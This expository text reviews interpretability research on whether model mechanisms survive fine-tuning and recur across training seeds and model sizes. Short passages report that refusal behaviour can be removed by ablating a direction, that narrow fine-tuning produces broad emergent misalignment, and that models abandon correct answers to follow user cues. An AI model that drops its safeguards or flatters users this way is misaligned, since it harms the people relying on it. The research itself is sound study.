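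Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, used a similar mixture for a task in which the mechanisms often give different answers. A text might refer to a technician as "they" and then to a customer as "she", and the model has to choose a pronoun for the technician. It could use the pronoun given for the technician ("they"), the most recent pronoun ("she") or the stereotypical one ("he"). No single mechanism explained the models' choices, but a mixture of all three accounted for 91% to 99.5% of their behaviour. The evidence for a mixture is stronger than the evidence for exactly three mechanisms, because the subspaces for the stated pronoun and the stereotype overlapped and could not be clearly separated.

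Even when a mixture of mechanisms describes a model well, their strengths may need to be measured again when the inputs change. Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted irrelevant sentences between the groups in their lists. The pattern stayed much the same even when this made the prompts ten times as long. With more filler, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional signal became vaguer. At 10,000 tokens of filler, the model had almost no positional information for the first half of the list, apart from the first group. The model still used the same mechanisms, but strengths measured on short prompts would no longer have predicted how much each one contributed.

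## Does a mechanism survive further training?

Developers often keep training a model after someone has studied its mechanism, for example to make it follow instructions, refuse harmful requests or do one task well. A prediction based on the mechanism applies to the new version only if the mechanism has survived. Without a theory of how the model learns, researchers can't tell from the mechanism alone whether it will survive, so they compare models before and after training.

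Such a comparison can show whether the same components still produce the behaviour, whether the network still runs the same algorithm, even if on different components, and whether the alignment map that researchers fitted before the further training still gives a high IIA without refitting. A map that still works is the most useful result, because researchers can keep monitoring or changing the variable without repeating the search.

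A map fitted before further training can stop working even if the network keeps the same algorithm. Suppose further training swapped the roles of the first-layer units in the hand-built equality network, so that $h_1$ and $h_2$ compared the second pair of objects and $h_3$ and $h_4$ compared the first. The network would give the same answers, using the same units and the same algorithm. But an intervention meant to change $B_1$ would now change the result for the second pair, and the old map's IIA would fall from 1 to 0.5. Refitting the map would restore IIA to 1.

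### Entity tracking before and after fine-tuning

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) is an early detailed comparison of Llama-7B, a language model from Meta, with three fine-tuned versions of it, which had further training on narrower data. Vicuna was trained on user conversations. Goat and FLoat were both trained on arithmetic problems, but Goat's training adjusted only small added weight matrices (LoRA), while FLoat's changed all of the model's weights.

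Each prompt described seven objects in seven lettered boxes, as in "The apple is in Box F", and the task was to name what one box contained. Training on arithmetic problems raised accuracy on this task from 66% to 82%, even though the problems had nothing to do with boxes.

Prakash and colleagues found a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama and tested the same heads in the other models. They replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with its average, which removed that head's information about the specific prompt. Faithfulness is the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's accuracy.

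| Model | Further training | Full model | The 72 heads alone | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, without LoRA | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

Random circuits of the same size scored 1% or less. The original heads do better in Goat than in Llama, which accounts for 7 of the 16 points Goat gained. The other 9 points depend on heads outside the circuit. When Prakash and colleagues searched for circuits in Goat and FLoat from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that contained nearly all of the original heads.

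This shows only that the components are largely the same. To find out what they compute, Prakash and colleagues used interchange interventions. In one example, the base prompt describes a document in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z, and the model has to say what is in Box X. The source prompt describes a book, a cup and a computer in Boxes A, B and C, and the model has to say what is in Box C. If a group of heads carries the object itself, copying its output from the source run into the base run should change the answer to "computer". If it carries the object's position in the list, the answer should change to "cross", the third object in the base prompt. They used another source prompt to test whether the heads carry the box's label.

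In Llama, two groups of heads mainly carried the position, and the last group carried the object. A fourth group, which acts earliest, responded to none of the tests. The groups had the same roles in all three fine-tuned models. These models therefore still used the same algorithm, which finds the position of the right object, passes it on and fetches the object there. The steps worked more reliably after fine-tuning, especially the fetching. The tests did not cover the lexical and reflexive mechanisms that later experiments found in longer lists, so those may have changed.

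### Patching between models

Prakash and colleagues then asked which step accounted for the improvement, using a method they call cross-model activation patching. Instead of copying activations between two inputs in one model, it copies them between two models on one input:

1. Run Goat on a prompt and record the outputs of one group of heads.
2. Run Llama on the same prompt, replacing the outputs of the corresponding heads with the recorded ones.
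3. Let the rest of Llama run, and check its answer.
4. Repeat over many prompts and compare Llama's accuracy with its usual 66% and with Goat's 82%.

Patching runs $\mathrm{Llama}_{X \leftarrow X^G(x)}$ on prompt $x$, where $X^G(x)$ is the value that the heads $X$ take in Goat on the same prompt. Patching only the heads that fetch the object raised Llama's performance to the level of the fine-tuned models. Patching the heads that pass on the position also improved it considerably. Patching would have failed if Goat had encoded the information in a form that Llama's later layers could not use, and nothing in Goat's training prevented that.

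The fetching heads' outputs in Goat also depend on everything Goat computed earlier in the run, so training may not have improved the heads themselves. Patching activations shows where information takes effect during a run, which need not be where training changed the weights (*Weight Patching*, 2026).

Further training may also improve a model through something other than the variable researchers have identified. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned on questions about months, whose activations represent quantities as positions on circles. Copying its circular coordinates into the original model raised accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Copying its activations along a small set of directions in which the two models differed raised accuracy to 73.0%. Those directions account for most of the gain, but what they represent remains unexplained.

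### Reusing an alignment map

Prakash and colleagues assigned roles to whole attention heads in Llama. These roles form a coarse alignment map, which worked in the other models without refitting. Reusing a map to a single direction in a layer would be a stricter test, because a small rotation of the encoding could make the map fail.

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for the variable that determines whether a model answers from the prompt or from memory. For example, if the prompt falsely states that Paris is in England, the model can answer England or France. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer either way on request, then used interchange interventions to fit one direction in layer 16. When they left the request out of the prompt and set the value along this direction instead, the model gave the intended answer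 in both modes for 83% of questions, compared with 95% with the request and no intervention.

The same direction worked for 73% of questions in the instruct model before the fine-tuning. It also worked in the pretrained model, provided the prompt included ten examples. It was much less effective in a version of the pretrained model that was separately fine-tuned on the task. Minder and colleagues suspect that this version's weights differed most from those of the model in which they fitted the direction.

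These tests mostly ran backwards, from a trained model to its predecessors, but predicting the effects of training requires a map that works forwards. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, estimated a similar direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct before training it further in nine ways. One was supervised fine-tuning (training a model to imitate example answers) on questions where the prompt contradicts the model's memory. Another was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

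Training with DPO and training by imitating examples both made the model follow the prompt more often, and subtracting the old direction undid much of the effect in each case. After this subtraction, the DPO model followed the prompt in 43% of its answers, compared with 70% after subtracting a random direction of the same size. For the model that had imitated examples, the figures were 27% and 67%. Separate searches of the trained models also found 7 or 8 of the 8 heads that were most important in the original model.

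However, adding the old direction to the original model, at a strength that caused no serious side effects, reproduced only 35% of DPO's gain, and subtracting it left more answers that followed neither source. Applying the same shift to every run is also a weaker test than an interchange intervention.

A direction found before further training may still work afterwards for one behaviour but not for another. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared directions for truth and refusal in Llama-3.1-8B before and after instruction tuning. On statements about cities, the pretrained model's truth direction changed the tuned model's true-or-false judgements about as strongly as the tuned model's own direction did (0.90 and 0.88, where 1 is a complete reversal). Removing the tuned model's own refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, but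 removing the pretrained model's refusal direction cut them only to 95%.

This doesn't prove that training replaced an existing refusal mechanism. The pretrained model refused only 21% of harmful requests, and removing its own direction lowered this to 17%, so there may never have been a good map for training to preserve. A similar doubt applies to *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), which reports separate searches for the carry variable of addition in two versions of a model. On 64 new pairs of problems, the best alignments worked once in one version and eight times in the other. Neither search found the variable, so the result doesn't show whether training moved it.

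### Conversion to masked diffusion

An ordinary language model predicts each word from the words before it. A masked diffusion model fills in blanks over several rounds, using the words on both sides. Developers can convert an ordinary model into a diffusion model by training it further, which is a much bigger change than teaching a model arithmetic.

In *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) compared two such pairs, Qwen2.5-7B with Dream and LLaMA-2-7B with DiffuLLaMA. For each model and task, they estimated how much each connection contributed to the answer and kept the top 1,000. Overlap is again the number of connections kept in both models divided by the number kept in either. Depth is the average layer, weighted by contribution.

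| Task | Qwen to Dream: overlap | Qwen to Dream: depth | LLaMA to DiffuLLaMA: overlap | LLaMA to DiffuLLaMA: depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name task | 0.193 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 0.088 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Give a later year | 0.290 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 0.054 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Reach a target number | 0.008 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 0.032 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Fill in a missing phrase | 0.225 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 0.018 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

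Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion largely kept the old computation for the name and year tasks, which a model can solve by reading from left to right, but rebuilt it for the other two. In one, the model has to combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target, so its first step depends on the result the last step must produce. In the other, it has to fill in a missing phrase that fits the text on both sides.

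An overlap of 0.193 means about 320 of the 1,000 connections were the same. Removing the shared connections cut accuracy on the name task to 28.1%, while removing the same number of the others left it at 92.4%. On the target-number task, removing the newly important parts of the early layers did more damage than removing random or late ones.

The shift in depth supports this conclusion better than the overlap does. In the Qwen pair, the missing-phrase task has a higher overlap than the name task, although its computation supposedly changed more. Neither measure shows which algorithm a model uses. A converted model could run the old algorithm in earlier layers, or a new one over some of the same connections. The analysis also used only problems that both models solved, about a fifth of the total for the target-number task. In the Qwen pair, conversion raised accuracy on that task from 24%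 to 48%, so some of the new computation may have made the improvement possible.

### Behaviour as a guide to changes of mechanism

A mechanism can also change while the answers stay the same. In a classic example, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, using 30% of the possible sums (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). The network soon got all the training sums right and nearly all the others wrong, which suggests memorization. Much later, its accuracy on the other sums rose abruptly, a phenomenon known as grokking.

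The final network represented numbers as positions on circles and added them by combining rotations. To see when this algorithm developed, Nanda and colleagues removed its contribution from the output at different points in training. Early on, the network still did well on the training sums without that contribution. Later the network did steadily worse without it, long before accuracy on new sums improved. The general algorithm had been developing alongside the memorized answers, and weight decay then removed the memorization. Training accuracy didn't show this change because it was nearly perfect throughout, and tests on new sums showed it only near the end.

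Conversely, training can change behaviour a great deal while the mechanism stays in place. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied why models abandon a correct answer after a cue such as "I think the answer is B". Pretrained models often followed these cues in plain text, and the attention heads responsible were already there before tuning. Tuning appeared to create the weakness when models were tested in chat format because most of the pretrained models could barely answer questions in that format.

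Training a pretrained Llama model on about 200 ordinary examples of assistant behaviour, none containing a cue, was enough to make it follow cues in chat format. Resetting eight heads, which the researchers had found in a different tuned version, reversed 54% to 73% of the changed answers. A final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, strengthened the effect of cues. To see how, Gupta and colleagues swapped attention patterns in six middle layers between the models before and after this stage. This moved each model's response to suggested answers 61% to 73% of the way to the other's.

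In the controls, some random sets of layers had an equally large effect in one of the two model families, apparently because they included a layer with an important head. Once Gupta and colleagues excluded such layers, random swaps moved less than 30% of the difference. The middle layers therefore matter, but the effect probably does not depend on them alone. Even so, finding these heads in a pretrained model could have warned researchers, when chat tests did not, that the model might start following cues after quite harmless training, though nobody made that prediction beforehand.

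### Which kinds of training preserve a mechanism?

Training seems most likely to preserve a mechanism when the model can already do the task fairly well. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) chose mathematical tasks that models initially did poorly. As the models improved, the circuits kept most of their components, but connections changed at two to three times the rate of components. Some of this change may come from the method used to find circuits, since repeated searches of an unchanged model can also return different connections.

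Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning disturbs a model less than supervised fine-tuning does. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning created many internal features that the original model lacked and erased others, while reinforcement learning made fewer and milder changes. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads in a 3-billion-parameter model trained on science questions. The circuit after supervised fine-tuning contained 52% of the original circuit's heads, compared with 68% after reinforcement learning.

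The 52% is only six percentage points above chance, because the circuits were so large that a random selection of the same size would have contained 46% of the original heads. For the model trained with reinforcement learning, chance is 51%, so its 68% is a clearer sign of preservation. But that model started from the supervised one, so reinforcement learning may have restored some heads rather than preserved them. The training method alone also doesn't determine whether heads survive, since supervised fine-tuning left the important heads almost unchanged in Gupta and Gupta's experiments.

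Preserving old mechanisms is not always desirable. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review, concludes that current fine-tuning methods mostly make shallow edits, which would help explain why people can easily undo training to refuse harmful requests. Harmful behaviour can also draw on existing structure. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more broadly. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that blocking one subspace throughout this fine-tuning prevented the broad misbehaviour, while blocking a random subspace of the same dimension left its rate at 27.5%. The random subspace may have carried less of the model's activity, so blocking it may have disturbed the model less, which could account for some of the difference. Adding activity in the persona subspace to the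 original model produced the misbehaviour without any fine-tuning.

*Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether an old mechanism can guide new training, and its results are discouraging. It tracked circuits in two models during supervised fine-tuning. Attention components changed much more than the MLP layers, and many important components changed even on a task where the model was already over 85% accurate. The paper's measure counts both new and strengthened connections as changes, so it may overstate how much the algorithm changed.

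They then found the 800 most important components for arithmetic before training, and allowed training to change only those. This worked better than training the whole model, but no better than training 800 random components. Choosing the components from a circuit found after an ordinary training run worked much better. That circuit was informative about what training needed to change, but it could be found only after training.

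## Do networks trained from different starting points learn the same mechanism?

A network starts training with random weights, which a program generates from a number called the seed. Two networks with the same design and training data but different seeds end up with different weights, even if they give the same answers. Findings about one support predictions about the other only if both networks share the relevant mechanism. The bracket experiments by Li and colleagues showed that similar test scores do not guarantee a shared mechanism.

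The order of the units in a layer is arbitrary, so two networks that run the same algorithm will usually store its variables in different places. To compare them, a researcher has to fit a separate alignment map in each network and check whether IIA is high in both.

### Five kinds of similarity

Suppose a researcher finds that two attention heads in layer 4 of a small language model link adjectives to their nouns. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks which parts of such a finding we should expect to hold in other models. The numbers of the two heads within their layer are arbitrary, so they should not carry over. Trott proposes five respects in which mechanisms in different models might correspond:

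- Function: the components do the same job, so that removing them has similar effects on behaviour.
- Position: they are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth.
- Timing: they appear at a similar point in training.
- Relations: they connect to other components in similar ways. For example, the heads that continue a repeated sequence depend on earlier heads that attend to the previous token.
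- Configuration: they occupy a similar region of weight space, the space of all possible settings of the weights.

Two mechanisms need only have the same function to count as the same. Agreement in other respects makes the match more convincing and helps researchers know where and when to look in a new model.

To try this out, Trott studied heads that attend to the previous token, in nine seeds each of four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each of the 36 models read ten English stories at 16 points in training, most of them in the first 1,000 of 143,000 steps. For a head $h$ and a text of $n$ tokens, the measure was the average share of attention that each token gives to the one before it:

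$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i, i-1).$$

The highest value in each model started to rise after about 1,000 steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all 36 models accounted for 95% of the variation in this maximum. The time courses of two models of the same size trained from different seeds correlated at 0.99 on average, compared with 0.95 for models of different sizes. Curves that stay flat and then rise at about the same step will correlate strongly, so these figures mainly show that the models share the timing of the rise.

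The heads' positions were less consistent. In the smallest model, the heads tended to appear in layer 3 for some seeds and in layer 4 for others, and agreement between model sizes was low. Someone with a new seed of Pythia could therefore predict fairly well when such a head would appear, but would have to search for it.

These results do not establish that the heads have the same function. The measure records where a head attends, and a head can attend to the previous token without passing on anything that later layers use. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott calls the measure purely behavioural and notes that identifying the function would take a causal intervention.

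### The clock and the pizza

Researchers can compare networks more closely on modular addition, the task in the grokking experiment by Nanda and colleagues, because they can write down what the networks compute. The task is to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by a fixed number $p$. On a clock face $p = 12$, so 8 + 6 gives 2. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on this task with $p = 59$ and described two algorithms in *The Clock and the Pizza*.

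Both start by placing the numbers on a circle. The number $a$ goes to the point $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$, where $w = 2\pi k/p$ and the frequency $k$ is a whole number that sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are. The clock algorithm, which is the one Nanda and colleagues had found, then adds the two angles. This requires multiplying coordinates of the two points, since

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb,$$

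and similarly for the sine. Each possible answer $c$ gets the score

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos w(a+b-c),$$

which is highest when $c$ is the right answer.

The pizza algorithm takes the average of the two points instead. Their midpoint is

$$\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big)\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\; \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big).$$

This point lies inside the circle, on a line whose angle is half that of the sum. The network then has to double the angle, and it can do this without multiplying, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$ and ReLU units can easily compute absolute values. The score for $c$ is approximately

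$$Q_{\text{pizza}} = \big|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big|\,\cos w(a+b-c).$$

The extra factor is the same for every $c$, so the right answer still gets the highest score unless the factor is zero. On a circle of 12 numbers with $k = 1$, the factor is zero for 1 and 7, and also for 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the algorithm cannot distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs nearly are.

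The next table applies the formulas to three pairs that add up to 40, using one circle with $k = 1$. The margin is the right answer's score minus the next highest score.

| Pair | Extra factor | Clock's margin | Pizza's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (20, 20) | 1 | 0.0057 | 0.0057 |
| (10, 30) | 0.48 | 0.0057 | 0.0027 |
| (5, 35) | 0.03 | 0.0057 | 0.00015 |

Both algorithms answer 40 every time. The clock is equally sure of all three pairs, whereas the pizza algorithm barely gets (5, 35) right.

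Trained networks only approximate the formulas, so they can make errors when the margin is very small. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a pizza network to one of its circles, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and for some values of $a - b$ it got every answer wrong. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, compared with 100% for a clock network with the same number.

Extra circles help because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle can be closer together on another. The pizza network had circles with frequencies 3, 17 and 44. If the three count equally in the formulas, the margin for (5, 35) rises from 3% to 19% of the clock's margin. The weakest pairs are then those 26 apart, such as (7, 33), with 7% of the clock's margin. So we need to know a network's frequencies as well as its type of algorithm to predict which sums are fragile.

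Both unmodified networks get all 3,481 possible inputs right. The difference between them matters when something alters the network, as removing circles did. Compressing the network or training it further might do the same.

An ordinary interchange experiment could miss this difference. If the high-level model has only one intermediate variable, the sum $a + b$, then copying the vector that encodes the sum from a source into a base changes the answer to the source's sum in both algorithms. If the network follows its formula exactly, IIA is 1 in both cases. The length of the pizza algorithm's vector depends on $a - b$, but it affects only the margin, and IIA counts only answers. To distinguish the algorithms, the high-level model would need a second variable for the distance between the numbers, and the experimenter would have to compare scores as well as answers.

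### Which networks learn which algorithm

A network's design strongly affected which algorithm it learned. Zhong and colleagues varied how much a transformer used its learned attention, from not at all (every position gets equal weight) to fully. Networks with little learned attention mostly developed the pizza algorithm, and those with a lot developed the clock, with a sharp change in between. In wider networks, this change occurred at a higher level of learned attention. Zhong and colleagues attribute the pattern to attention's ability to multiply, which the clock requires, while the other layers compute absolute values more easily. Some networks may combine the two algorithms, using some circles for one and some for the other.

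Many networks fit neither description. Among transformers that reached 100% validation accuracy, only 34% of those with one layer and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers in circles. The rest used lines or three-dimensional curves, whose algorithms Zhong and colleagues left for later study. Their criterion for a circle was strict, so some of the excluded networks may have arranged the numbers in near-circles. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls circular structure a robust regularity across studies of modular addition and cites *The Clock and the Pizza* among them. That is true of the networks researchers have explained in detail, but those networks may not be typical of what training produces.

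### Other group operations

Modular addition is one example of a group operation, in which combining any two elements of a set gives another element. Reordering five objects is another. There are 120 possible reorderings, and doing one after another always amounts to a single reordering. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed one algorithm for all such tasks:

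1. Turn the elements $a$ and $b$ into matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$.
2. Multiply them, which gives $\rho(ab)$, the matrix for the combined element.
3. Score each candidate $c$ by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})$, which is largest when $c = ab$.

For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is $2\cos w(a+b-c)$, so the algorithm is the clock algorithm. Most groups have several basic sets of matrices, called irreducible representations, and a network can use any selection of them, just as it can use several frequencies for modular addition.

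Chughtai and colleagues trained two kinds of network on seven groups, with four seeds each. They concluded that all the networks used this algorithm, but that the choice of representations varied with the seed. They then trained 50 more networks on the reorderings of five objects. Most often a network used two representations, typically a four-dimensional one and a one-dimensional one that records only whether a reordering takes an odd or even number of swaps. Others used a different selection or more than two, and none used the six-dimensional representation. The networks also learned the representations in different orders. Chughtai and colleagues call this weak universality, meaning that the networks share a family of mechanisms, but which members of it each network uses is partly arbitrary. Under strong universality, every network would learn the same features and circuits.

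Later work disputed even the shared algorithm. Stander and colleagues examined the same kind of network on the same task and argued that it sorts elements into cosets, which are equal-sized sets like the odd and even numbers, instead of multiplying matrices. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that the matrices are present but act by permuting a finite set of learned vectors, a structure both sides had missed. This finding partly reconciles the two accounts.

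Wu and colleagues then tested their explanation on each network separately. They wrote a program that uses a network's weights and the proposed explanation to compute a guaranteed lower bound on the network's accuracy. If the explanation is wrong for that network, the bound is still valid but will be low. For networks trained on reorderings of five objects, the program ran three times faster than trying every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful bound. For the remaining networks, the explanation may be incomplete, or the calculation may underestimate their accuracy by too much. In either case, an explanation that works for one seed still has to be checked on others.

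### One algorithm at a coarser level

The clock and pizza algorithms look more alike when described in less detail. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of one algorithm, modelled on the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, a number from 0 to 90 can be found from its remainders when divided by 7 and 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10, because each remainder limits it to a coset (the numbers that share that remainder) and only 10 is in both.

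This doesn't work directly for 59, because 59 is prime. McCracken and colleagues therefore define approximate cosets, sets of numbers close together on a circle of a given frequency. In their account, each first-layer neuron responds to one such set, and the network finds the answer by combining sets from several frequencies. They compare this to a standard search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures. As evidence, they replaced the neurons' activity with fitted waves, and accuracy stayed at 100% in a wide range of networks and training settings.

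This shared description does make a prediction, about how many frequencies a network needs. If $m$ frequencies are random and the modulus is $n$, then with probability at least $\rho$ every sum has a margin above $\delta m$, provided that

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2 - 2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}.$$

For $n = 59$, $\rho = 0.95$ and $\delta = 0.1$, six frequencies are enough, and for a modulus a hundred times larger, nine are. In the clock, pizza and other networks that McCracken and colleagues trained, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. They cannot explain why networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding are an exception. These networks learn nearly every possible frequency, of which there are 29 when $n = 59$.

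The theorem does not give the pizza's margins, because it adds up scores of the clock's form and leaves out the pizza's extra factor. With frequencies 3, 17 and 44, the clock's smallest margin is 1.06, but the pizza's falls to 0.07 when the two numbers being added are 26 apart. The structure that the two algorithms share predicts how many circles to expect, but not which sums are fragile.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the clock does not occur in practice. They took one clock network and one pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained, and compared the inputs to neurons of the same frequency in the first layer after attention. In both networks, the inputs formed the filled disc that comes from averaging points on a circle, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of their variation.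 The supposed clock network also responded more strongly when $a$ and $b$ were close, which Zhong and colleagues had taken as a sign of the pizza. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues found similar results in hundreds of other networks.

A theorem in the same paper explains the disc. Each neuron responds most to a certain value of $a$ and a certain value of $b$. The inputs to the neurons form a disc if these two preferred values always match, and a torus (the surface of a ring) if the two values are independent. Neither case produces the plain circle that the clock requires. Networks that received the two numbers side by side instead of added together learned the torus.

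That is good evidence against a clean division into two algorithms, though the networks do differ. Zhong and colleagues proposed two measures to tell clocks from pizzas. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that neither measure always separates networks with learned attention from those without it, but one still differed strongly on average between the two groups in their data. Some neurons in networks with learned attention also carried a term that depends directly on the sum, as in the clock. Two networks can therefore share the geometry of one layer and still differ in how their margins vary.

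The following table lists four descriptions of the pizza network with frequencies 3, 17 and 44, from coarse to fine.

| Description | Networks it covers | What it predicts beyond the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Computes $a + b$ modulo 59 | All that solve the task | The answers |
| Combines approximate cosets from several frequencies | All the types McCracken and colleagues studied | Roughly how many frequencies to expect |
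| Averages points on circles | Mostly networks with little learned attention | Margins that depend on $a - b$ |
| Averages points on circles with frequencies 3, 17 and 44 | This network and any other that happens to learn the same frequencies | Pairs 26 apart are the most fragile |

Each description in the table makes more predictions than the one above it but applies to fewer networks. To predict what a retrained network will do, one can therefore use the most detailed description that holds across all the seeds, but must measure any finer details in each new network. In modular addition, that means measuring the frequencies, which is much less work than discovering the algorithm again.

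### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Checking whether two networks share an algorithm normally requires working out the algorithm of at least one of them. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a method that skips this step. They define an interpretation as an algorithm stated at a chosen level of detail, and its implementations as the networks it correctly describes. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations. The distance between their sets of implementations measures how close the interpretations are to being equivalent.

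Nobody can list every implementation, so the method produces a sample. It assumes that a network keeps its interpretation when one changes components that don't matter to the task. The procedure for networks $h_1$ and $h_2$ is as follows:

1. Make two variants of $h_1$ and two of $h_2$ by altering such components.
2. Measure how well a linear map can turn the activations of one variant into those of another, and the reverse.
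3. Score 1 if the two variants of $h_1$ are at least as close to each other as one of them is to a variant of $h_2$, and 0 otherwise.
4. Do the same with the roles of $h_1$ and $h_2$ exchanged, and add the two scores.
5. Repeat $n$ times. If the total is $s$, the result, called congruity, is $1 - |s/n - 1|$.

If the networks share an interpretation, a variant of $h_2$ should be as close to $h_1$ as another variant of $h_1$ is, so each comparison is like a coin toss. Ten rounds give 20 comparisons. A total of 11 gives a congruity of 0.9, which suggests a shared interpretation, and a total of 19 gives 0.1.

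Sun and Toneva prove bounds in both directions between the distance of two interpretations and the difference in the networks' activations, $d_{\text{repr}}$. Under assumptions that include a limit on how sharply activations can change when a circuit changes slightly, two interpretations can be close only if $d_{\text{repr}}$ is small, apart from some error terms. In the other direction,

$$d_{\text{interp}} \le \kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + d_{\text{repr}} + \text{error terms},$$

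where $\kappa$ is the greatest distance between two implementations of the same interpretation. A coarse interpretation has very different implementations, so its $\kappa$ is large and similar activations then guarantee little. A third result relates these quantities to the comparisons in step 3.

The best test used known algorithms. Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four were based on sorting and two on counting, and 100 transformers of varying shapes were trained to implement each. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It also reflected how similar the algorithms were, averaging 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. But the training forced each network to follow a given algorithm, and networks that find their own solutions may be harder to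 classify.

They also applied the method to the name task in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Earlier circuit studies had found that models within each family solve the task the same way, but that the two families differ. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them, although two pairs from different families scored higher than expected, for unclear reasons. This agrees with the circuit studies, but it is weaker evidence than the test with known algorithms. GPT-2 and Pythia differ in training data and many design details, which could make their activations dissimilar even if both solved the task the same way. Comparing retrained copies of a single model, such as the nine seeds of each Pythia size, would avoid that problem.

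The method doesn't require the experimenter to state the algorithm, but it does require them to choose a level of detail. Sun and Toneva prove that without a fixed level, any two networks that give the same answers count as equivalent. In practice, the experimenter sets the level by deciding which changes to a network to treat as harmless when making variants. If changes to the margins are treated as harmless whenever the answers stay the same, a clock network and a pizza network may count as equivalent. Someone who needs to predict which sums will fail first would have to exclude those changes.

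## Does a mechanism found in a small model recur in larger ones?

Experiments on small models take much less compute than experiments on large ones, so researchers often work out a mechanism in a small model and hope that larger ones share it. A model's size is its number of parameters, the weights that training adjusts, and can range from tens of millions to many billions within one family.

The high-level model can recur in a larger network, but the alignment map cannot carry over directly. A direction in a layer of 2,048 units has no counterpart in a layer of 4,096, and the larger network usually has more layers too. Researchers can test whether the high-level model recurs by fitting a new map, as they do for retrained networks. Knowing the small network's algorithm gives them a hypothesis, but they still have to locate the algorithm's variables in the larger one.

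### Four tasks in the Pythia models

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, an early and broad comparison, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. All sizes of Pythia learned from the same set of about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the same order, and each is available at 154 points in training.

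The tasks were simple enough for small models. Besides the name task, the models had to choose "he" or "she" for a named person, complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, and choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys on the cabinet". For each model, task and point in training, Tigges and colleagues estimated how much each connection contributed to the answer. They then looked for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when all other connections carried activations from a contrasting prompt.

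Heads with the same function appeared at similar points in training across model sizes. Heads that continue repeated sequences appeared in most models soon after 2 billion tokens. Heads that copy the right name appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, just before or while the model learned the name task. All models except the smallest ended with about the same performance, but the models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters learned the name task more slowly than those with 410 million to 2.8 billion. Searching these two larger models for circuits would have taken too much compute.

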